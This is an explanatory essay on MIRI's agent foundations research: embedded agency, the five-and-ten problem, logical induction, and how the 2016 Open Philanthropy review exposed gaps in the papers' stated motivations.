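# How the reasons for agent foundations research are passed on

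## What agent foundations is and what a problem framing is

Agent foundations is a small branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Its researchers ask basic mathematical questions about reasoning and decision-making, such as how a reasoner should assign probabilities to facts it has not had time to work out, or what it means for a machine to choose the better of two actions. They hope the answers will make it easier to align machines much more capable than people. Most of this research began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which published its first research agenda in 2014.

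Anyone can read the resulting theorems in papers, but the reasons for choosing these problems over others have spread less systematically, through conversation, workshops and forum posts. Finding out why somebody wanted a proof can be harder than checking it, even though checking it takes some training in logic.

### Agents outside their world

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, a chess program, or a future AI system. The standard mathematical models of an ideal agent go back to Ray Solomonoff in 1964 and Marcus Hutter in 2000.

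Solomonoff dealt only with prediction. His idealised reasoner receives one bit at a time from an unknown source and has to predict the next. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's first agenda, credits this setup with answering three questions: which worlds the reasoner considers possible (every one that a computer program could generate), which it favours in advance (the simpler ones), and how to score it (by its predictions). Simpler worlds are those that shorter programs generate. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, so every extra bit halves the weight. The reasoner discards any program that contradicts the data it receives.

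Hutter added actions. His agent, AIXI, sends an action *a* to its environment on each turn and gets back an observation *o* and a reward *r*. On turn *k* it picks

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \ldots a_m)=o_1r_1 \ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the simplicity weights of every program *q* that would produce the given observations and rewards in response to the given actions. The square brackets contain the rewards from now until the final turn *m*. The alternating sums and maximums cover every possible future, weighting the environment's possible responses and selecting the best action at each of the agent's turns.

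No computer could run AIXI, since the calculation never finishes. Researchers in agent foundations have a different complaint, which is that AIXI is treated as separate from the world it acts on. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call this sort of agent "dualistic" and compare it to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and because he is not in the game, he never has to think about himself. Hutter accepts the description. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist and also use the video-game comparison.

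A real machine is a physical object inside the world it is trying to affect. Demski and Garrabrant call this situation embedded agency and illustrate it with their second character, Emmy. She differs from the first character in four ways. No clean boundary separates her inputs and outputs from everything else, and if copies of her exist, it is unclear which events count as her actions. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store even one complete hypothesis about it. She can reason about and alter herself. She is made of the same material as her surroundings, and her parts can break or work against each other.

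One obvious repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions by the same rules as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter found that people usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. They tested it in a very simple environment that repeats the agent's last action back to it, and proved that for some sequences of actions the repaired model never learns the pattern, although ordinary AIXI's model does. The proof lets an adversary pick the actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence. With a standard adjustment that makes the probabilities add up to one, the repaired model does learn every deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter prefer an earlier MIRI construction that uses "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that answer questions about machines which themselves consult the oracle, and that randomise wherever a paradox would arise. This construction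 still assumes unlimited computing power. The question therefore had a decent but partial answer in 2025.

### The four problem areas

Demski and Garrabrant sort Emmy's difficulties into four areas, with a warning that the four overlap.

Decision theory concerns how an agent inside its world can compare actions at all. Suppose a program has to take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its only goal is to get as much money as possible. It should take the $10 bill. But if the program can read its own source code, it may be able to prove which bill it will take. If it does, asking what would happen if it took the other bill means asking about something it has proved impossible.

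The difficulty in embedded world-models is representing a world bigger than oneself. Soares and Fallenstein describe a sealed box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that takes in a ball and drops it out of one of two chutes. Standard probability theory lets a reasoner be unsure which machine is in the box, but under the theory a reasoner who knows the machine also knows where the ball will come out. A real reasoner could have the complete blueprint and still not know, because tracing the mechanism takes too long. Uncertainty about claims that already follow from what one knows is called logical uncertainty.

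Robust delegation is about trusting a successor. Someone visiting a new city plans the driving route in advance and trusts their later self to handle the rest. An AI system that improves itself must also trust a successor, as must people who build a system cleverer than they are. They need grounds for that trust even though they can't predict the successor's every move, since anyone who could would already be as clever.

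Demski and Garrabrant also discuss problems inside the agent, which they call subsystem alignment. An agent that builds houses might delegate the staircase to a sub-agent that cares only about stairs and has no reason to avoid damaging the rest of the house. The same problem could arise with subsystems that nobody meant to create, because a wide enough search for solutions can find one that itself pursues a goal.

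### Result, problem and framing

A reader could know all of this and still not see why anyone should spend a career on it. The case of the two bills, known in the literature as the five-and-ten problem, illustrates the difference between a result, a problem and a framing.

The result is a theorem about a program that has its own source code and that of a tiny universe, which pays out whichever bill the program takes, a five or a ten. The program searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the five I get *x* dollars, and if I take the ten I get *y* dollars". If it finds one where *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, the program always takes the five, even though this rule looks foolproof.

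The proof relies on Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. By this theorem, anyone who can prove □P → P can prove P, where □P means "P is provable". Let P be the statement "if the program takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". If P were provable, the program would find the proof and take the five, since 5 is more than 0. The first half of P would then be true because taking the five does pay 5. The second half would also be true because the program did not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. So if P is provable, P is true. The program can prove this by the same reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and it finds that proof and takes the five.

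The problem that the theorem bears on is how to interpret "what would happen if I did B" for an agent that will in fact do A. Soares and Fallenstein had already posed this problem in general form in 2014, when they asked for a theory of counterfactuals that always identifies the best action open to a given agent in a given environment. The theorem rules out one natural candidate for such a theory.

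A problem's framing is the account of what is confusing about it, why it matters for alignment and what would count as progress. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the ordinary concept of choosing stops making sense even when everything about the world is known and the agent need only pick the larger pile of money. They think developers who build powerful systems with such confused concepts will be in a bad position, and they doubt that the normal course of AI research will clear up the confusion. A sensible reader could easily get this framing wrong and suppose that MIRI expected future AI systems to pass up money and wanted to fix the bug in advance. Demski and Garrabrant reject that reading outright. They do not expect real systems to fail because they are bad at counterfactuals, or expect anyone to write them in formal logic.

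What counts as a solution depends on how the reader frames the problem. Suppose someone makes the agent act at random now and then, so that over many similar games it learns from experience what the ten is worth. A reader who took the puzzle for a bug would call it fixed. Demski and Garrabrant consider this patch and find it inadequate because random acts teach an agent only what happens when it acts unpredictably. They imagine a candidate for a job as a security guard whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer would reject a candidate with a standing disposition to steal, but the candidate would never learn this by experimenting with random theft, since a one-off theft might go unpunished.

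Soares and Fallenstein used chess to explain what they counted as progress. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the full tree of moves and countermoves. The tree is far too large for anyone to build that player, but after Shannon people knew what a practical chess program was approximating. The agenda's stated aim was to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. A newcomer who judges the field by working software is using a standard its founders never set for themselves, though it is fair to question whether theirs was the right one.

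The same problems can also have more than one framing. Demski and Garrabrant describe their four areas as largely a rearrangement of the 2014 list. The earlier agenda presented the problems as things that would be useful to understand for alignment, whereas Demski and Garrabrant present them as parts of one central mystery about how agency works. They say they are leaving aside the longer argument over whether AI safety needs these particular insights, so their introduction, the best known on the subject, gives only part of the case for it.

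MIRI calls the goal of the research deconfusion. In a 2018 update on MIRI's research, Nate Soares explained this as becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He was excited about logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, less because of any theorem in the paper than because nobody could write down such a theory a few years earlier. In a footnote, he apologised for how poorly his own academic papers explained what had confused him beforehand.

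### Unwritten knowledge

Soares's apology doesn't settle whether he could have done better. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for abilities that people have but cannot describe, such as riding a bicycle. Its opposite is codified knowledge, which someone has written down fully enough for a reader to use without the author's help. Polanyi thought no knowledge could be completely codified. According to the book chapter *Introduction: Tacit Knowledge: Between Habit and Presupposition* (2014), he held that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable".

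Harry Collins, who studies how scientists work, found Polanyi's term too broad. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. The publisher's description of the book defines relational tacit knowledge as things we could describe in principle if someone put in the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society and not to any individual in it, as Taber explains in *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (2013), a review of the book. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to other reviewers, Collins singled out the relational kind as the key to telling the three apart. It is also the kind that matters most for MIRI, and it covers everything that could be written down but has not been yet. According to Commoncog, a blog that summarises Collins's scheme, such knowledge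 stays unwritten because people either do not know how to make it explicit or do not want to. Soares's apology fits the first reason, and MIRI's decision in 2018 to keep most new results private fits the second.

A problem framing seems to be relational knowledge, because it consists of claims and arguments. People have written some of these down, so it should be possible to write down the rest. It is less clear whether research taste, a researcher's judgement of which problems and partial results are worth pursuing, is also relational. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI used to require an extremely close fit on research taste from its hires, which suggests that it looked for taste more than it tried to teach it. If taste is collective knowledge in Collins's sense, a newcomer would have to pick it up by working among people who have it, and a longer paper would not help much.

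### Who did the work, and when

Few people have worked on agent foundations. MIRI's main papers and staff announcements name about a dozen over ten years. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives the whole organisation's budget as $1.75 million for 2016 and plans for $2.1–2.5 million in 2017. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists five new research staff, including Demski. The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* says the organisation did not try to expand it.

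The main dates are these:

- **2013–2014:** MIRI makes agent foundations its focus and publishes the agenda, whose core it calls highly reliable agent design.
- **2017:** MIRI starts a second, largely private programme that relies on building software. This becomes its main focus, while its 2017 fundraising post promises continued work on agent foundations.
- **2018:** MIRI adopts its "nondisclosed-by-default" policy. In the same year Demski and Garrabrant release the first version of *Embedded Agency*, which they substantially updated in August 2020.
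- **2020–2021:** Soares writes that the 2017 programme has "largely failed", and MIRI begins to scale back its alignment research.
- **2023–2024:** MIRI turns to policy and public communication. At the end of June 2024 the agent foundations team leaves to continue as independent researchers.

Those researchers did not give up the subject when they left. If they had, and nobody who had ever talked with them was available to explain it, the theorems and most of the problem statements would survive. Whether the framings would survive is much less clear, and the answer affects how to interpret the field's small size. The field may be small because the reasons for the work reached too few people in a usable form, or because plenty of people understood them and found them weak. Someone could also accept the reasons and still stop, which is roughly what happened at the top of MIRI. Its June 2024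 newsletter attributes the split to Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team and had come to doubt that this kind of work would produce significant results in time.

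## What the formal papers record and what they leave out

In January 2015 Soares and Fallenstein wrote that nobody had a satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty. In their abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they called for a better one so that people could build "highly reliable artificial reasoners". MIRI researchers published two smaller papers in April 2016 and a paper with a partial theory that September. Soares co-wrote all three papers and also described the thinking that led to them, so readers can compare that thinking with what was published.

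### The puzzle

Nobody has computed the 10^100th decimal digit of π, and a sensible person with nothing else to go on would put the chance that it is a 7 at about 10%. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this answer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why with a similar digit. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so in logic "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Under the laws of probability, a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so someone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is a 7. If the claim is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so the claim must have probability 0.

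*Logical Induction*, a set of talk slides by Garrabrant, Critch and colleagues, includes a table comparing logical uncertainty with the ordinary kind. The probability that a ten-sided die shows a 7 is 10% after a minute's thought, a day's thought or unlimited thought. The probability that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7 is also 10% after a minute, but it falls to 1% after a day and to 0 with unlimited thought.

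Logicians call a set of probabilities coherent if every theorem gets probability 1 and the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims add up. Coherent probabilities describe where a reasoner would end up after thinking forever, and no computer program can produce them. In 2012 Abram Demski proposed programs that only approach coherence as they run. Approaching coherence is too weak a requirement, because a program can meet it while giving a theorem any probability until it finds the proof.

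### Two partial answers

In *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, an April 2016 post on MIRI's blog, Soares described what was missing. A good reasoner should respect logical relations between claims it cannot yet check. For example, before it can run a program, it should see that "this program outputs an even number" and "this program outputs an odd number" exclude each other, and give them probabilities that sum to at most 1. It should also respect frequencies, and give a late digit of π a 10% chance of being a 7 because about a tenth of the earlier digits were 7s.

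Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, worked on logical relations. They consider an algorithm M that gives each sentence φ a probability M_n(φ) on each round n, and they call it inductively coherent if it meets three conditions. The probability of a contradiction must go to 0. The probabilities must settle down along any sequence of sentences in which each provably implies the next. And for any three sequences of sentences φ, ψ and χ in which exactly one of the three is provably true at every position,

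$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \big[M_n(\phi_n)+M_n(\psi_n)+M_n(\chi_n)\big]=1$$

The sentences have to be quick to write down, but their proofs can be extremely long. If every φ_n is a theorem and every ψ_n and χ_n is a contradiction, the contradictions' probabilities go to 0, so M_n(φ_n) has to go to 1. If a fast program can list a family of theorems, M's probabilities for them eventually approach 1 about as fast as the program lists them, even when the lengths of the proofs grow faster than exponentially.

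They showed that such an algorithm exists by describing one. It draws programs at random, favouring short ones, and reads each program's output as a list of claims. It accepts a list if it finds no contradiction with what it has already accepted. A sentence's probability is the chance that it ends up accepted.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) addressed frequencies in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. They borrowed a standard setting from machine learning in which a predictor consults a collection of forecasters and gives more weight to those with good records. The unusual difficulty in their version is that a predictor facing ever larger computations has to wait ever longer, without limit, to find out whether it was right.

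Because of the delays, total score can fail to identify the better forecaster. Suppose the outcomes are coin flips, but the environment repeats the first coin's result once, the second's 10 times, the third's 100 times and the fourth's 1,000 times, and forecasters must make all their predictions about a coin before they see it. The best possible forecaster always says 50% and loses a quarter of a point per prediction under squared error. A gambler always says heads with complete certainty and loses either nothing or a full point per prediction. If the first three coins come up tails, the gambler has lost 111 points and the best forecaster 27.75. If the fourth then comes up heads, the gambler's loss is still 111, but the best forecaster's is 277.75. The lead can keep switching in this way forever. The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a sparse selection of predictions,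 chosen so that feedback on each one arrives before the next. A run of 1,000 identical outcomes then counts at most once. The theorem guarantees that EvOp's predictions converge to the best possible ones only on subsequences for which some forecaster in its collection already makes them.

Suppose a computation returns an error on one input in ten. The first algorithm's filter tests for consistency and doesn't use the past error rate. A random program that prints only "error on input 5,000" is about as short as one that prints only "no error on input 5,000", and neither contradicts anything until somebody runs the computation. In the conclusion of *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues admit that they have no reason to expect their method to arrive at one in ten. EvOp does use past records, but it has no rule that connects one claim to another, so where it lacks an ideal forecaster,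 its probabilities for "even" and "odd" need not add up to 1.

In the April post, Soares said the methods for one problem did not seem to help with the other and that the two solutions looked hard to reconcile. He later said more strongly that the obvious algorithm for each ability rules out the other. The abilities themselves were compatible, since five months later the same group had a single algorithm with both.

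### Logical induction

The new method treats probabilities as prices. Each sentence φ has a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and a price of 30 cents on day *n* means the reasoner gives φ a probability of 30% that day. While the market runs, a "deductive process" slowly supplies proved theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this process to a community of mathematicians submitting proofs to a database. The reasoner's task is to set good prices before the proofs arrive.

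A trader is a program that reads the prices and places orders. Suppose another program will print a single whole number after running for years. The market sells shares in "it prints an even number" at 40 cents and shares in "it prints an odd number" at 35 cents. A trader buys one share of each for 75 cents.

| Which claims are true | Shares pay | Trader's gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Even" only | $1.00 | +$0.25 |
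| "Odd" only | $1.00 | +$0.25 |
| Neither | $0.00 | −$0.75 |
| Both | $2.00 | +$1.25 |

The bottom two rows are impossible, but the paper's rules count them as possible until the deductive process has produced enough theorems to exclude them. Until then, the trader could be down by as much as 75 cents or up by as much as $1.25. Afterwards it is 25 cents ahead in every remaining case, and it doesn't need to predict what the program will print. It can then repeat the trade on the next mispriced pair. After 40 rounds it has made $10, without ever risking more than 75 cents of its original money. If the prices had added up to $1.25, it would have sold one share of each, collected $1.25 and owed only $1.

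If the market goes on making this mistake forever, the trader's winnings have no limit. That is what exploitation means here. Write T_i for the trader's orders on day *i*, P for the history of prices, and PC(D_n) for all the ways of marking sentences true or false that fit the theorems proved by day *n*. Each such marking W gives a value for the trader's holdings. The trader exploits the market if the set

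$$\left\{\,\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big)\;:\;n\in\mathbb{N}^+,\ \mathbb{W}\in\mathcal{PC}(D_n)\right\}$$

has a floor but no ceiling: limited losses and unlimited gains. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. "Efficiently computable" means that the trader works out its strategy for day *n* in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*.

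The criterion weakens the older requirement that a person never accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by arguing that someone who breaks them will accept one. But a bookmaker who knows one more logical fact than the customer can always draw up such bets, so a person could be safe only by knowing every consequence of what they know. Garrabrant and colleagues ask for safety only against bookmakers with limited computing time.

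Traders must also respond smoothly to prices. A trader may buy less and less as a price rises, but it may not jump from buying to selling at a threshold. A sentence stating that its own price today is below 50 cents shows why. At 49 cents the sentence is true and everyone should buy, but at 50 cents it is false and everyone should sell. No price is stable if traders jump between the two, but if they respond smoothly, there is a price in between at which they neither buy nor sell, so the price can be stable despite the paradox.

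Their proof that such a market exists uses two programs. The first, TradingFirm, combines all the efficient traders into one, giving less and less weight to traders further down its list and keeping each within a budget. The second, MarketMaker, takes the firm's orders on day *n* and finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^−n dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The firm's total gain therefore never exceeds 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which adds up to $1. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, because it includes a slice of that trader. Since the firm's gains are limited, no efficient trader can exploit the market.

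Both abilities from the April papers follow from the criterion. Take any *k* sequences of sentences that are quick to write down, where exactly one sentence is provably true at each position. Their prices satisfy

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n^1)+\cdots+\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n^k)\;\to\;1$$

since otherwise a trader like the one in the table would get rich. For frequencies, suppose a sequence of claims is true a fraction *p* of the time, and no efficient method, even one that watches the market, can pick out a subsequence where the fraction differs. The price of the *n*th claim on day *n* then approaches *p*. If it kept dropping noticeably below *p*, a trader could buy on each of those occasions and profit on average. So the market gives late digits of π a 10% chance of being a 7, provided that they really are hard to predict.

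Garrabrant and colleagues think the method can do both because its experts, the traders, have smaller jobs. In the usual ensemble methods, each expert predicts the world and the algorithm weighs their predictions. A trader doesn't need a view of the world and can correct just one kind of error. One trader can correct prices that break a rule of logic while another corrects prices that don't reflect a frequency, and the market's prices incorporate both corrections.

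Another result is that a logical inductor gives positive probability to any consistent set of axioms that a program can list. Solomonoff's ideal predictor can fail to do this, as Soares describes in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016). His example is Peano arithmetic, the standard formal theory of whole numbers, which has infinitely many axioms. If the predictor is fed the truth values of sentences as a string of bits, it assigns probability zero to all the axioms being true together, so it can't go on to reason from them.

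The algorithm is impractical because MarketMaker finds its prices by trying one candidate set of beliefs after another. No program can compute in advance how long a logical inductor will take to become confident in a given theorem, since such a program could decide whether any sentence is provable, which no program can do. The criterion also constrains only the long run, so if someone set every price to zero on the 23rd day, the result would still count as a logical inductor. In MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the blog post that announced the result, Soares called the algorithm "computable (though inefficient)". He and his co-authors compared it to Solomonoff's predictor, which nobody can run either but which has the same basic idea as many working statistical methods.

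### How Garrabrant reached the problem

Later in 2016, Soares defended the two April papers against the charge that they were technically unimpressive. He agreed that the proofs were easy once somebody knew what to look for, and said the main one in the frequency paper took less than a week. What impressed him was how Scott Garrabrant, the lead author, had arrived at the problem. He described four steps:

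1. Garrabrant noticed that AIXI fails at tasks that involve reasoning about itself, and that the failure is deep and has no easy patch.
2. He noticed that the missing ability might be learning mathematical theorems while respecting how some of them can help to prove or disprove others.
3. He noticed another candidate, which was learning theorems while respecting how often similar-looking claims had turned out to be theorems.
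4. He noticed that the most straightforward ways of formalising these two abilities do not provide each other, and that the obvious algorithm for either one rules out the other.

The introductions of the three papers contain less than half of this.

| Step | *Inductive Coherence* | *Asymptotic Convergence* | *Logical Induction* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI fails at reasoning about itself | Absent | Absent | Absent |
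| Respecting logical relations | Main subject | A remark about other people's work | One of 17 desirable properties |
| Respecting frequencies | Absent; raised in the conclusion | Main subject | One of 17 desirable properties |
| The obvious methods conflict | Absent; a hint in the conclusion | Absent | Absent |

Where an ability does appear, Garrabrant and his co-authors recommend it on other grounds. *Inductive Coherence* opens with computations that require too many resources to run, and cites work on numerical methods and simulation. *Asymptotic Convergence* starts with the example of a physics simulator that has to predict where a ball will land, and its related-work section mentions web browsers that fetch pages in advance. *Logical Induction* begins with mathematics students wondering how much a new result about prime numbers should raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture.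 These are all reasonable motives for studying the problem, but they give readers no reason to connect the papers with AI alignment. Nor would a reader of one April paper learn that it was mainly of interest in combination with the other. Soares counted the two as a single result when he listed MIRI's best recent work, and he thought neither was particularly compelling alone.

Soares is an interested party, and he reconstructed these four steps after the papers had been criticized. His April blog post makes them more believable, because in it he compared the two abilities months before the criticism and wrote that "it is difficult to get both at once". In a footnote he traced the work to forum posts in which Garrabrant was responding to Solomonoff's theory, on which AIXI is built. Apart from the specific complaint about AIXI and self-reference, the steps were therefore on record at the time,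 but only on a blog and a research forum.

The blog post does not explain why an alignment researcher should care about the digits of π. Soares gave his own reason in comments for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had commissioned reviews of MIRI's papers. In his argument, a function *f* takes an AI system's next action, written as a number, and returns how good the universe will be if the system takes that action. The system's whole task is to find an input that makes the output large. The definition of *f* determines all its values, but no reasoner has time to work them out, so choosing an action is a problem of logical uncertainty. Picking the right *f* means picking the right reading of "if the system takes that action", which requires decision theory. Soares found it worrying that nobody knew how to do either part even in principle. All three introductions omit this argument, which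 links logical uncertainty to the five-and-ten problem in a few sentences.

The comments also show that a paper's subject can easily mislead people about its purpose. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar published *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, about how a computer system for checking proofs can reason about itself. Soares recalled that the paper "strips out the AI motivation entirely". But he was relying on memory, and one reviewer found brief allusions to safety, while another mentioned self-updating programs as a motivating scenario. Still, a reader could easily conclude that MIRI expected to build AI systems out of theorem provers, which Soares said was "in no way the goal". He wanted to encourage people who verify software to develop tools that could one day help with adaptive, safety-critical systems. His group used logic because mathematics has no better tool for stating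 claims such as "this program outputs 7".

The three introductions justify Soares's 2018 apology for his academic papers. *Logical Induction* presents a precise problem with a history going back to Bernoulli, 17 properties that a solution might have, and an algorithm that has 12 of them. It leaves out the period when the authors did not know which properties mattered, or that two of them would be in tension.

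### Why the motivation dropped out

The papers leave out these reasons partly because of their intended audience. Each April paper was written for an existing research community in that community's terms, one for probabilistic logic and the other for online learning. Soares thought online learning was a poor fit. He explained that the real problem behind *Asymptotic Convergence* is to run all possible programs side by side, announce each result as it comes in, and learn to predict the programs that finish late. "Yeah, weird setup, I know," he added. He had predicted that specialists would object to the lack of standard simplifications, and said most of these would have broken the link to the problem his group cared about. A specialist who did not know about that link would see a familiar problem made needlessly hard. Soares believed that MIRI could contribute most on questions that suit no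 established field, and gave this as part of the reason for having a nonprofit work on them. Choosing such questions also makes it hard to find a journal or conference where the reasons would seem natural.

The later history of the main theorem follows this pattern. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues presented a short version at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). The new title uses a term that philosophers and economists would recognise, and the abstract describes the criterion and its consequences without mentioning AI. Talks left more room for the reasons behind the work. In his plan for an hour on logical induction, Andrew Critch set aside ten minutes for motivation "from AI safety and other fields".

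*Logical Induction* runs to more than 120 pages. Its introduction takes up about ten, including a long survey of earlier work, and refers to AI only as a neighbouring field. The authors bring up their interest in AI reliability around page 67, in the discussion. They write there that scientists will find it easier to design robust systems if they can relate practical shortcuts to an ideal method known to behave well, and that existing theories fail when a system must reason about itself. This is close to the missing first step about AIXI. The authors had space to say it at the beginning but chose to address mathematicians and philosophers first. Page limits may have mattered for the conference version, but they cannot explain this choice in the full paper, and Soares does not mention them in his comments.

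Good answers in this area also tend to hide the work that went into them. In an email that Soares appended to his comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he expected the techniques that eventually matter for safe AI to have simple cores, about three paragraphs long. He predicted that a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He saw complicated proofs as a sign that researchers were still flailing. If he is right, readers of a successful paper will find it hard to imagine the confusion that came before it unless the author describes it. The argument is also convenient for MIRI, because a result that looks obvious may simply be obvious. The two April papers do not settle which is the case, since their proofs were easy by Soares's own account and the evidence that the problem was hard to find comes mostly from him.

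Some of the reasons may not have been ready to publish. Soares wrote in the same comments that choosing which loose threads to pull on is a matter of mathematical intuition, and that passing on the reasoning behind such intuitions "turns out to be really difficult". In September 2016 he was still promising blog posts about why MIRI had chosen this thread.

### Whether the overviews fill the gap

The 2014 agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, one of the two general accounts of the field, supplies only part of the missing motivation. It has a section called "Why These Problems?" and about a page on logical uncertainty. Its example of a machine in a sealed box explains the puzzle to a newcomer better than the openings of the 2016 papers do, and its discussion of Shannon and chess explains why an algorithm that nobody can run might still count as progress. But the agenda predates the division of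 the problem into logical relations and frequencies, which MIRI announced as a new result in April 2016, so it gives a reason to study logical uncertainty but no hint of how Garrabrant broke it down.

Demski and Garrabrant published the first version of *Embedded Agency* two years after the theorem. They use the characters Alexei and Emmy to explain why AIXI is the wrong model for a machine that is part of its own world, which is what the 2016 introductions lack most. They don't address whether AI safety depends on solving this problem, so a reader has to go back to the agenda for that part of the case. The April 2016 blog post is still the clearest source on the conflict between the two obvious methods.

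## The 2016 Open Philanthropy review as a test of the papers

The 2016 Open Philanthropy review is the best-documented case of experts trying to work out MIRI's reasons. Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI and found the research hard to judge, so it asked twelve experts to assess recent papers. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought the work mattered. Soares wrote down in advance what he expected the reviewers to conclude, and afterwards he answered them point by point.

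### How the review worked

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Three were finished papers: *Inductive Coherence*, *Asymptotic Convergence* and *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, which is about a proof-checking system that reasons about itself. The fourth was *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy on logical uncertainty. The fifth was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential.

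Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as external reviewers. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, also wrote reviews, with two advisers on each of the four papers. Dewey and Christiano reviewed an in-person presentation on logical induction. The advisers and the staff responsible for the grant then met for a day to compare impressions.

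The external reviewers and the advisers had different jobs, which Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained in an email that Soares reproduces. The external reviewers were to judge the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and how much the results improved understanding of reasoning under deductive limitations. Beckstead told them not to consider AI risk. Only the advisers had to say how MIRI thought a paper's questions related to AI risk, so an external review that never mentions alignment is not evidence that its writer missed the point.

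The reviewers also had sources besides the papers. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five by outsiders and four by advisers. The review forms for two of the three papers linked to a MIRI blog post, and one outsider quoted from it. Some of the advisers had followed MIRI's work for years. What the reviewers got right about MIRI's motives could have come from the papers, the blog post or what they already knew of MIRI's work.

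### Forecasts and outcomes

Beckstead asked for the odds that reviewers would find each paper "good", "meh" or "bad". The table gives Soares's odds that external reviewers would answer "good", next to what those reviewers concluded. The reviewers did not use these labels, so the last column paraphrases their conclusions.

| Paper | Forecast of "good" | What the external reviewers concluded |
|---|---|---|
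| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | One did not find the results particularly interesting, and the other was not very impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | One found gaps in the proofs and only vague relevance, and the other thought it added very little |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | Very mixed (reviews unpublished) |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | An important milestone, exceptionally well written |

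Soares also predicted that most reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* would find it well written and correct, but would not quite understand what problem it was meant to solve. One outside reviewer called the paper clear and its theorems apparently correct, but asked why anyone should care about sequences of sentences in which each implies the next, the subject of one of the paper's three conditions. Soares was wrong about *Asymptotic Convergence*. He had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect, but a reviewer listed several problems in the main proof. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

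The proof-checker paper, which Soares remembered as stripped of its AI motivation, was the biggest surprise. He had given it a one-in-ten chance of a good external review. Its only outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project, whereas one reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Proof checking is an established field with its own standards, and a specialist could apply them without knowing why MIRI cared about the result. The proof-checker reviewer still counted the link to self-updating software as part of the paper's contribution. The advisers, who had to judge the paper's value for safety, were less enthusiastic. One thought it about as promising as other safety research. The other called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it less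 promising than usual.

MIRI (2016) responded that the reviews were generally negative and mostly in line with the forecasts. As Open Philanthropy noted, MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. The accuracy of the forecasts is therefore weak evidence about the research, but they do show that Soares knew his papers failed to explain their purpose to outsiders.

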